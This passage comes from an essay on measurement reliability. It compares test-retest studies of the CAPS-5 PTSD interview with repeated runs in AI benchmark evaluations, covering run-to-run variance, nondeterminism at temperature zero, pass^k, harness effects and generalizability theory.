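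If a patient had two bad nightmares in the last week of March and none in April, an interviewer asking about the past month would count both on 31 March and again on 7 April. By 30 April, neither would count. Matching nightmare ratings on 31 March and 7 April would show that the patient described the same two nights consistently, but they would be almost no evidence of whether the nightmares had continued.

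A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that 80% of the variance in people's true monthly severity comes from lasting differences between them, and the other 20% from ups and downs that are independent from one day to the next. The ups and downs in two monthly averages would correlate at .77 after a week, because the periods share 77% of their days, and at zero after a month. The stability of true scores would be:

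after one week: .80 + .20 × .77 = .95

after one month: .80 + .20 × 0 = .80

If the interview had a reliability of .95 and there was no carryover, the retest correlation would be about .91 after a week and .76 after a month. These figures are only illustrative, because patients' bad spells last longer than a day, which would raise both. The drop from a week to a month comes entirely from the two interviews covering fewer of the same days, not from a change in the kind of patient or in the interview's precision.

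The overlap helps in judging the error in today's score, because the true answer to "how severe were the symptoms in the past month?" can't change much in a week. The French design is better for predicting whether a patient will still have similar symptoms next month, because its two interviews ask about periods that share no days. Its single-interview ICC of about .89 is therefore stronger evidence of lasting symptoms than an ICC of .92 from periods that share 23 days.

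A week is also short enough that the German patients could still remember what they had said, although their new interviewer did not know the earlier results. In the French study, the same interviewer called back by phone or video, so the interviewer might also have remembered the patient and repeated an earlier judgement. The extra weeks make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The version of the interview matters for the same reason. Two interviews about the past week share no days if they are a week apart. Remigio-Baker and colleagues, whose .78 opened the comparison with AI benchmarks, asked service members about the past week. The coefficients they quote come from Weathers and colleagues' evaluation, which covered PTSD diagnosis, and the standard version for a current diagnosis asks about the past month. Even if readers knew the interval in the original study, they would not know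 how well those coefficients apply to the past-week version.

### How the interval gets lost

The abstract by Weathers and colleagues gives the .83 and the .78, but not the interval or the number of people interviewed twice. Rivest-Beauregard quotes both figures without an interval, then a few pages later gives the average French interval and its spread. *A Multi-Method Approach to a Comprehensive Examination*, a protocol for a study of intimate partner violence, and Remigio-Baker and colleagues (2026) also quote both figures. *Validation of the PCL-5 in Dutch trauma-exposed adults* quotes the .78.

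This habit is understandable, because the methods section of a paper about concussion or partner violence has room for one sentence on each measure, and readers can look up the reference for more. But the sentence is meant to assure readers that the measure is stable, and without the interval they cannot tell over what period. Leaving out the interval also makes studies look easier to compare than they are. Cwik and colleagues describe their coefficients as comparable to those of earlier studies, including the US one, without comparing the intervals, although .92 and .78 are fairly far apart.

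Wojujutari, Idemudia and Ugwu (2024) list no test-retest intervals in their meta-analysis, *The assessment of reliability generalisation of clinician-administered PTSD scale*. They combined results from 15 studies. They say that five of these reported test-retest reliability, but do not name the five. They give a pooled coefficient of .82 and an I-squared of 88.7%. I-squared is the share of the variation between estimates that exceeds what chance would produce in samples of that size. They suggest that the variation probably reflects differences in "assessment intervals or sample characteristics", but do not test whether coefficients vary with the interval.

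The I-squared of 88.7% probably reflects differences in reliability between parts of the interview, not between studies. Wojujutari and colleagues publish five pooled retest coefficients: .85 for the total score, .85 for re-experiencing, .78 for avoidance, .83 for thinking and mood, and .78 for arousal. Their average is .82, the same as the overall result, and calculating I-squared from them and their confidence intervals gives about 89%. So the original calculation seems to have treated the total score and the four groups of symptoms as five studies. Lower reliability is unsurprising for avoidance, which has just two items. The interval is unlikely to explain the differences, since a retest study measures every group of symptoms after the same wait.

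The analysis may also include reliability coefficients for the wrong instrument. Five of the 15 included studies have titles that describe them as evaluations of the PCL-5, a questionnaire about the same 20 symptoms as the CAPS-5 that people fill in themselves. Four of these are from South Korea, Germany, Brazil and Pakistan, and the fifth was in people with serious mental illness. The titles do not prove that there was an error, because researchers often evaluate the PCL-5 by comparing it with CAPS-5 interviews and could report the reliability of both. In the Brazilian case, the reference itself may be wrong, because the same first author also published an evaluation of the CAPS-5 in 2021.

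A sixth entry is the published protocol for the German study, which described the plans and contained no results. The meta-analysis lists its sample size as 219, which was the recruitment target, as Cwik and colleagues explain in the finished article. The final sample was 288. The protocol still received the grade "very good" for reliability on the COSMIN checklist. Wojujutari and colleagues also cite a 2023 version of the German results, so they may have taken a real coefficient from there and attached it to the wrong reference. Either way, the pooled .82 can't show how stable CAPS-5 scores are over any particular period.

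### Why the longest wait has the highest coefficients

Of the two studies in the table with a known interval, the French one had the longer interval and the higher coefficients. If time were the main influence, the French coefficients should be lower, because the patients had more time to change and their two interviews covered different days. Other features of the studies explain much of the published ranking. The French kappa comes from a group in which almost everyone had PTSD. The order of the ICCs reverses if the French figure describes an average and the German one does not, and at .89 and .92 they would be too close to distinguish in samples of 75 and 87.

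The choice of interviewer could also favour the French study. A new interviewer may ask different follow-up questions or judge the same answer more strictly, which adds disagreement unrelated to the time between interviews. In the German study, independent raters listened to recordings of 113 first interviews and agreed with the original interviewer on every diagnosis, but 11 of 87 diagnoses changed when a different interviewer repeated the whole interview. Differences in scoring the same answers therefore can't explain most of the changes. The patients must have given different answers, because their symptoms had changed, they remembered the month differently or the new interviewer asked in another way.

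In every study that reports both, the ICC was lower between interviews than between raters. The ICCs between raters and between interviews were .96 and .92 in the German study, .98 and .86 in Jackson, and .91 and .78 in Weathers and colleagues. The gap is about three times as large in the last two studies, whose abstracts omit the interval. A longer interval could explain the larger gap, but so could greater differences in how interviewers asked their questions or a narrower range of severity among participants. For example, the same error of 4.6 points would give an ICC of .92 in a group with the German standard deviation of 16.3 points and .78 in a group with a standard deviation of 9.8.

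Rivest-Beauregard had data that could have separated the effect of time from some of these other influences. All 100 people waited an average of 47 days, and the 75 who returned on time waited an average of 31, so the 25 who returned too late must have waited about 95 days on average. Comparing the coefficients for these two groups would have shown how reliability differed between a wait of one month and a wait of three, with the same translation and the same interviewers used for both conversations. The thesis does not report a coefficient for the 25. It would have been imprecise with so few people, and patients who return late may differ from those who return on time, but this comparison would have tested the interval more directly than comparing a German clinic with a French one.

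## The case that a fixed AI model needs repeated runs, not a waiting period

None of the CAPS-5 studies could fully separate error from real change or memory. The case for repeated runs starts from the claim that a tester can rule out change and memory for an AI model, so the length of the retest interval would make no difference.

A snapshot has the same weights on Friday as it had on Monday. If every run starts in a fresh session, nothing from an earlier run reaches the model, so it cannot remember its answers, improve with practice or get tired. In the equation for the retest correlation, stability is then 1 and the correlation of errors is 0:

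r = (reliability × 1) + (1 − reliability) × 0 = reliability

The interval could only affect r through those two quantities. A rerun after a minute therefore has the same expected result as a rerun after a year. Psychologists have to find a gap that suits the test, but any gap works for a fixed model, so the tester may as well choose the shortest.

Classical test theory began with an imaginary pupil who takes the same test repeatedly without learning from it. A tester can actually test a model this way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that a language model can give independent answers to the same question, whereas people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. Its data include around 1,000 answers from each model to each question in MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. A tester can therefore estimate a model's true score as closely as the budget for runs allows,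 while a person's has to be inferred from one or two sittings.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* applies this reasoning to psychological tests given to models. It calls independent runs "the direct computational analogue of repeated administration". It recommends a separate session for each run but does not call for a waiting period between runs. It also recommends 5 to 100 runs, or enough to reach a chosen precision, such as a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 on a five-point scale.

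The workflow also lists silent model updates, which the provider makes without announcing them, as a source of variation between runs, alongside random sampling and rounding in the computation. It describes these updates as the greatest threat to reproducibility. Ten runs on one afternoon would probably miss an update made the following week, so the argument for skipping the waiting period depends on how good the evidence is that the model is fixed.

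### Two kinds of uncertainty in a score of 80%

Much of the current practice for reporting uncertainty in benchmark scores goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. If a model does K runs on n items, the variance of its average score is:

variance of the score = (item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

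Data variance, also called item variance, comes from the choice of items. Prediction variance, also called within-item variance, comes from sampling different answers to the same item.

With pass/fail items and one run, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of items passed. The standard error is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of items. For a score of 80% on 500 items, that is √(.80 × .20 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points.

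The standard error of 1.8 points includes both the uncertainty from the choice of items and the noise of a single run. Suppose a model always solves 340 of the 500 tasks, always fails 40 and has an even chance on the other 120. Its average score is 80%, so the total variance is .8 × .2, or .16. An even chance has a variance of .25, so the mean within-item variance is .25 × 120/500, or .06. The remaining .10 is the variance between items, which on its own would give a standard error of 1.4 points.

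If the 500 tasks stay the same, only the average variance between runs on the same task, .06, affects how much the score varies. The standard deviation is then √(.06/500), or 1.1 points, for one run and 0.35 points for the mean of ten runs.

| How far is the score likely to be from... | One run | Mean of ten runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's average on these 500 tasks? | 1.1 points | 0.35 points | 0 |
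| the model's average on all tasks of this kind? | 1.8 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

The first row is enough to judge whether a rerun would give the same score. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a drop from 82% one day to 80% the next is no sign that the model has changed. The first row is also enough when only these particular questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance.

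A company that wants to know how well the model would fix bugs in its own software needs the second row, and must also assume that its bugs resemble the benchmark's. Running the benchmark ten times instead of once helps this company little, since it only reduces the uncertainty from 1.8 to 1.5 points.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Miller shows how wrong this assumption can be on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but accounting for the shared passages raised it to 1.34.

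Testers can estimate the noise between runs more precisely by using the results on each item instead of only the total scores. The obvious method, taking the standard deviation of the totals, ignores each item's record of passes and failures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* considers 100 questions that a model answers by coin flip, five times each. An estimate of the variance from the five totals would typically be off by about 70%. Averaging the variances of the individual questions would reduce the typical error to about 3%.

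### What more runs can buy

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which first appeared in June 2026, measured both variances for 16 models. The researchers took 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and wrote two versions of the prompt. Each model attempted each problem five times with each prompt, and LeetCode's own judge graded the resulting 15,840 programs. For each model and prompt, the researchers sent the five attempts to the provider in the same batch, with no waiting period between them.

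The study's main measure is the variance of a one-run score divided by the variance that would remain after endless runs, which shows the most that repetition could help. For the invented model with 120 even chances, this ratio would be .16/.10, or 1.6. With the more detailed prompt, the real models had a median ratio of 1.34 and a range of 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so endless runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repetition would help little because an average of about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs.

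The study also shows that repeated runs can mislead if treated as independent results. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on 99 problems with five runs each. Treating the runs as 495 independent results gives a 95% confidence interval 8.6 points wide. That is about twice as wide as the correct interval for its score on these 99 problems (4.1 points), and about half as wide as the correct interval for its score on problems of this kind (18.2 points). With intervals of the second kind, the researchers could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard.

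They advise doing two or three runs, which is enough for a rough estimate of the two variances, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. More runs make sense if new problems are expensive to write and check. They estimate that five runs are best when a new problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one attempt at it.

These figures come from single programs written at a low temperature of 0.3, and agents can vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, using two harnesses and two temperature settings for each model. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

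We can estimate the variances from these figures. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, this implies a within-item variance of about .11, half of the total. The ceiling would be about 2, higher than the detailed-prompt estimate for any model in the LeetCode study. This estimate is rough because it relies on ten totals, but it suggests that repetition helps more with agents than with single programs.

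Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that, with the median standard deviation, a tester would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, 36 runs for a one-point improvement, and two runs for a five-point improvement. A two-point gain between single runs of two agents may therefore be due to chance. The calculation covers only repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a gain would extend to other tasks.

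Repeated runs are most useful for comparing models. Two similar models tend to find the same items hard, so an unlucky choice of items lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends comparing models item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that in these comparisons, variation between runs typically adds more noise than the choice of items, and that averaging over runs can remove this variation. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that each score around 50% on a single run would need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them item by item and averaging over runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

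Some benchmarks now include repeated runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials of every task. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran a model on its testers' own servers five times and got a mean of 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The overall score varied little because changes on single scenarios mostly cancelled out, even though 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others.

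*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents three times each and found a similar pattern. An agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points. We can also use the published scores to calculate a coefficient like the ones psychologists use. The correlation between the agents' scores in any two rounds is between .91 and .98, partly because their average scores range widely, from 12% to 36%. This high correlation would not help anyone choose between the two agents that averaged 26.2% and 25.6%, which swapped places between rounds.

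### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the piece of text with the highest weight, so it makes no random draws. Its output can still differ between runs, so a single run may not be enough.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

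Rounding makes runs differ only when the computer does the additions in a different order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the changes in order mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size affects how the server's software splits up the additions, so other users' requests can change the last digits of a calculation. This usually has no visible effect, but when two options for the next piece of text are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses and therefore what it writes afterwards.

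Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time). They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

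The company then rewrote the parts of the software that do the additions so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. After this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new software was slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the new software.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors, like batch size, can change a model's responses. The effect is especially strong for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

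Small differences between runs can grow even more with agents. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. With a different harness, the same model scored between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten runs at temperature zero.

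Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being measured. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. A tester who chose zero to make results repeatable would have underestimated how well the model performs in normal use.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it may only turn within-item variance into item variance. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so the within-item variance disappears but the item variance triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but more runs can no longer reduce any of it. If the model answers in one token without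 reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability it gives to the correct answer as its score, which removes sampling noise without changing the temperature.

### Sampling seeds and training seeds

A tester who uses the same sampling seed for all five runs will get nearly the same results each time, which makes the model look more consistent than users will find it. Measuring the variation between runs requires a different sampling seed for each one.

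A new training seed produces a model with different weights. The argument that a fixed model cannot change between runs therefore applies only to reruns with new sampling seeds. A developer who wants to know whether a training method reliably produces better models has to train several models rather than rerun one.

The formula for run-to-run noise doesn't apply to training seeds either. Sampling draws affect each item separately, so their effects tend to cancel out over 500 items, but a new training seed may make a model slightly better or worse at many items at once. If it raised the chance of success on every item by two percentage points, the average would rise by two points however many items there were.

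*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, fewer did. The effect of the training seed seems to depend on the benchmark.

### pass^k

An average score over repeated runs doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds at the same task. Pass^k measures this as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The more optimistic pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

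To estimate pass^k, testers run each task more than k times and count the successes. If an agent solved a task on eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only successes. The task's score in the pass^5 average is therefore 56/252, or 22%.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run with one harness, had a pass^5 (success in all five attempts) of 15.5% and a pass@5 (success in at least one of five) of 52.9%. Its pass^5 would be about 0.5% if it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, and 34.4% if it always solved the same tasks. The measured value is between the two because the agent solves some tasks dependably and many only sometimes.

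A reliability coefficient such as an ICC computed over items counts consistent failure as well as consistent success, whereas pass^k counts only consistent success. In the LeetCode study, Qwen-Turbo had an ICC of .95 but passed only 32.3% of the problems on all five runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ICC of .66 and passed 75.8%. Qwen-Turbo was more consistent largely because it kept failing the same problems, so Gemini would be the better choice for anyone who needed working programs.

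For pass/fail items there is an exact link between the two when k is 2. Over a fixed set of items, pass^2 is the average of the squared chances of success, which equals the item variance plus the square of the average score, p. So:

ICC = (pass^2 − p²) / (p − p²)

The hypothetical model that always solves 340 tasks and has an even chance on another 120 would pass both of two attempts on 74% of tasks. Its ICC is (.74 − .64) / (.80 − .64), or .625. The pass^2 of 74% alone is not enough to calculate the ICC, because a model that always solved 74% of tasks and always failed the rest would have the same pass^2 but an ICC of 1.

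pass^k can never rise as k increases, so a figure means little without its k. The invented model has a pass^5 of about 69%. With endless attempts it would approach 68%, the share of tasks that the model always solves.

### Different actions with the same verdict

All of these measures start from a score for each attempt, but an agent can get the same score twice for doing two different things. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, studied this with MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated electronic health records and order tests, drugs and referrals. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on their own hardware, using 50 tasks and temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature five times with identical inputs, for 1,000 runs in total.

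The researchers compared the orders as well as the pass/fail verdicts. At the higher temperature, Llama placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the clinical content differed, such as the dose or the type of test. On a magnesium task, for example, Llama ordered a gram of medication in one run but recorded an observation in another.

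In 22 of the 43 tasks, the verdict was the same on all five runs, always a failure. A reliability coefficient based on verdicts would count those 22 tasks as perfectly consistent. The results show that a tester who repeats runs must decide what counts as the same result, and that a pass/fail score may be too coarse. They do not show that agents succeed inconsistently, because no task had both five passes and a change in what the agent ordered. Results from small models are also weak evidence of how often this happens with stronger ones.

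These figures also depend on the number of runs. Each additional run gives an agent another chance to do something different, so the share of tasks with at least one difference can only grow. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task disagree, which was 78% for Llama and 29% for Qwen at the higher temperature. That rate does not automatically grow with more runs, so other researchers can compare it with theirs.

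### What has to stay fixed

Fixed weights are not enough to make a waiting period unnecessary. Everything else that affects the score has to stay the same as well.

A description of the weights needs to include their numerical precision, because the same model can be run at several. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Qwen at four bits per weight and repeated the higher-temperature test at eight. At four bits, Qwen sent orders to inconsistent addresses in 8 of the 20 tasks in which it ordered anything, and left out an order on some runs in 4 of them. At eight bits, the address problem disappeared, but omissions affected 12 of 22 tasks. If a provider changed the precision without changing the model's name, a retest would be testing a different system.

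The serving software and hardware affect the rounding, as the Feynman experiment showed. Ten runs in a quiet hour sample only the batch sizes of that hour, so they cannot show whether busy hours raise or lower scores on average.

The choice of harness can affect a score far more than random variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one harness and 34.9% with the other, while its standard deviation between runs was under two points with both. The small standard deviation from a first session therefore can't be used to estimate how much the score will change if someone updates the harness before the second.

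Even a scorer that consists only of code can score the same output differently from run to run. LeetCode's judge rejects programs that run too slowly, and the same program may pass or fail depending on how busy the judge is. In the LeetCode study, 7.3% of attempts exceeded the time limit. For agents, the environment must also be reset before each run. Files left over from the first run could help or hinder the second, which would be a form of carryover even though the model's weights are fixed.

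Stored answers would cause more extreme carryover. If software between the tester and the model saves a reply and returns it whenever the same question is repeated, testers will get identical answers and learn nothing about the model from the repeated runs. The psychology workflow recommends turning off such storage or adding a unique label to each prompt.

Testers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can control all of these conditions, so they can replace a delayed retest with repeated runs in a single session. Those who use a provider's API usually control the harness and the scorer but not the serving software, and they have to trust that the provider has not changed the weights. Repeated runs within a session do not test that assumption. In the LeetCode study, the requests in a batch could take hours to process, and the researchers did not know the order in which the provider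 handled them, so they could not have detected a change during that time. They suggest recording the time of each request, which would at least let testers check whether early and late results differ.

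## The case for stating every condition that varied

Fixed weights make a waiting period unnecessary only if the harness, the scorer and the provider's software also stay fixed. On the third view, time is only one of the conditions that may change between two administrations, so a report should name all of them and state which ones stayed the same.

The CAPS-5 studies show why reporting only the interval is not enough. The German coefficient, unlike the French one, includes disagreement between interviewers, but a reader who knew only the two intervals would think nothing else differed between the studies.

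Two further rules in the 2014 Standards support this view. Under Standard 2.1, testers should state the range of replications over which they evaluated reliability and justify that choice. The comment on this standard separates conditions that stay fixed, such as time limits, from those that may differ between administrations, such as tasks, raters and occasions. Under Standard 2.6, testers should not treat coefficients for different kinds of variability as interchangeable unless they define measurement error in equivalent ways. By the same reasoning, a standard deviation over five sampling seeds can't replace one over five harnesses, even though both are in percentage points.

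Lee and Harris add that investigators who choose a coefficient without thinking about what counts as a replication still make assumptions about it. If the coefficient covers different sources of error from the ones they had in mind, they should explain this to readers.

### Splitting the error into components

Classical test theory puts everything that separates an observed score from a true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides that term by source. Suppose that several people answer the same items on several days. One person's score on one item on one day is then a sum:

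score = overall average + person + item + day + (person × item) + (person × day) + (item × day) + remainder

The "person" term is how far this person's average lies above or below everyone else's. The "item" term is positive for an easy item, and the "day" term is negative if, say, noise outside the room lowered everyone's score. The terms in brackets are interactions. A person × day interaction means the same day suited some people better than others.

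Each term has a variance, called a variance component. Once researchers have estimated the components, they can predict the error of a planned test by dividing each component by the number of conditions the test would average over. Doubling the number of items halves the person × item component but leaves the person × day component unchanged.

Which components count as error depends on the claim. If noise on the test day lowers everyone's score by two points, the ranking stays the same, so the day component is irrelevant to a comparison of people who took the test together. It does matter for a pass mark, because someone who needed 60 points and got 59 would have passed without the noise. The person × day component is error in both cases.

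In an AI evaluation, models take the place of people. *Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, links prompt sensitivity, random sampling, disagreement between raters and the choice of items to variance components in this way. The main conditions correspond roughly as follows:

| Condition | When people take the test | When a model takes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions on the form | The benchmark's tasks |
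| Repetitions on one occasion | Seldom useful, because people remember | Runs |
| Occasions | Days or weeks | Days or weeks |
| Wording | Usually fixed | The prompt |
| Administration | Paper or computer, phone or face to face | The harness |
| Scoring | Interviewers or markers | Code, a judge model or a person |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls the variance between items data variance and the variance between runs prediction variance. Benchmarks with equal scores can differ in both. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with logical arguments to check. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their performance varied more between table questions. Adding runs would therefore improve precision more for the logic score,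 while adding questions would improve it more for the table score.

An AI model can also be a condition instead of the thing being measured. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, a 2025 study, 30 people took the test, and seven AI raters and two human raters scored their essays.

### Ten runs on one day or one run on each of ten days

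Take the invented model from the discussion of repeated runs, which has an even chance on 120 of 500 tasks. Its score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, or a variance of 1.2. The mean of ten runs therefore has a run-error variance of 0.12. Now suppose that the day matters too, perhaps because the provider's servers are busier on some days than others, and that it adds a standard deviation of 1 point. The two components average out at different rates:

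variance of the mean = day variance / number of days + run variance / total number of runs

| Design | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on one day | 1 + 0.12 = 1.12 | 1.06 points |
| 1,000 runs on one day | 1 + 0.0012 = 1.0012 | 1.00 points |
| One run on each of two days | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.10 | 1.05 points |
| One run on each of ten days | 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22 | 0.47 points |

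Adding more runs in one session does not remove day-to-day variation. Two runs on different days give a slightly more reliable score than ten on the same day, and cost a fifth as much.

A tester who did all ten runs on one day would not notice the problem. The runs would differ only through sampling, so the tester would calculate a standard error of 0.35 points and report a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7. That interval would contain the model's average over all days less than half the time.

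The one-point day effect is made up, but the same thing happens with real judges and prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judge models scored the same pairs of answers using five wordings of the instructions, and the average over all 15 combinations was the target. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and wording did reasonably well with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for one judge and one wording.

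### Who is being compared

A standard error needs a list of conditions. A reliability coefficient also needs a description of the group, because it compares the error with the differences between test-takers. Suppose that a benchmark score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is:

15² / (15² + 1.5²) = 225 / 227.25 = .99

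Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is:

2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 4 / 6.25 = .64

The error is the same in both groups, and only the spread of the models' true scores differs. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, the benchmark would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of models about 97% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second.

A coefficient is suitable for a claim about a ranking, but a standard error is better for a claim about one model, such as that it solves at least 75% of a company's test tasks. Other models' scores don't affect that claim, yet adding a few very weak models to the leaderboard would raise the coefficient.

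Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows how much the choice of systems can matter. Judge models scored answers from systems that ranged from 2024 models to current ones. On a set of questions Anand had chosen to separate systems well, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores. Among ten current frontier models, the share fell to 1.9%. On MT-Bench, an established set of open-ended questions, it fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. A single judge would rank two adjacent systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

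An ICC computed across questions instead of models depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires agents to combine information from several documents. With web search, GPT-5 was right 77% of the time and had an ICC of .496, while GPT-4o was right 64% of the time and had an ICC of .735.

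GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o. The published figures imply a variance between attempts at the same question of .089 for GPT-5 and .063 for GPT-4o, but this difference accounts for only about a third of the gap in ICC. Most of the gap arises because fewer of the questions were hard for GPT-5, so difficulty varied less. If the questions had varied as much in difficulty for GPT-5 as they did for GPT-4o, GPT-5's ICC would have been .66.

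Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers who are replacing one agent with another inside a larger system to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This advice is a problem because an agent that answered every question correctly every time would have no ICC, since its scores would have no variance to divide. Developers who want consistency would do better to look directly at the variance between attempts.

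### Why agreement looks high near 100%

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of items that get the same result on two runs. It can be calculated without estimating variance components, but it is misleading when a model passes or fails nearly every item.

If a model has a 98% chance of passing each item, independently on every run, its failures on the first run don't help predict its failures on the second. Two runs would still agree on 96% of items (.98² + .02²), because both usually pass. If the model instead always failed the same 2% of items, agreement would be 100%. Agreement therefore ranges only from 96%, when failures have no repeatable pattern, to 100%, when they repeat exactly. For a model with 50% accuracy, the range is 50% to 100%.

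Kappa is 0 in the first scenario and 1 in the second. But it would depend on very few cases, like the French kappa for the CAPS-5, because a model with 98% accuracy on 500 tasks fails only about ten per run.

The same problem arises near 0%. On the hardest level of GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of .304, while GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of .629. They concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable. However, GPT-4o had higher raw agreement, which we can calculate from their variances. Two attempts at the same question had the same result about 91% of the time for GPT-4o and 81% of the time for GPT-5.

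Both comparisons are correct. GPT-4o nearly always failed, so chance would have produced 88% agreement, and its actual agreement was only slightly higher. GPT-5's agreement was far above the roughly 51% expected by chance. Someone who wants to know whether a rerun would give the same result should use the raw agreement, and someone who wants to know whether the agent has a stable set of questions it can answer should use the ICC. If a report calls either figure "consistency" without giving the accuracy, readers may confuse the two.

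### Rewording the questions

Users phrase the same question in many ways, but a benchmark usually has one fixed wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wording in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, then gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models. They kept the answer options in the same order, and they took each model's most probable answer so that random sampling could not explain any change.

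On average, 15 to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the six wordings, depending on the benchmark. To measure the effect on overall scores, Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing a wording at random for every question. They ranked the models by median score on these versions and compared this ranking with the original. Kendall's tau was above .9 on every benchmark, which means that about 95% or more of the model pairs kept their order.

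That is reassuring about large differences between models, but it doesn't show whether two models one point apart would keep their order. The 34 models' averages ranged from 24% to 87%, so they resemble the group with a standard deviation of 15 points in the calculation above, in which almost any measure would produce a stable ranking.

The scores were less stable than the ranking, and most fell when the questions were reworded. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the mixed versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. If the original were just one wording among many, about as many models should have gained from rewording as lost.

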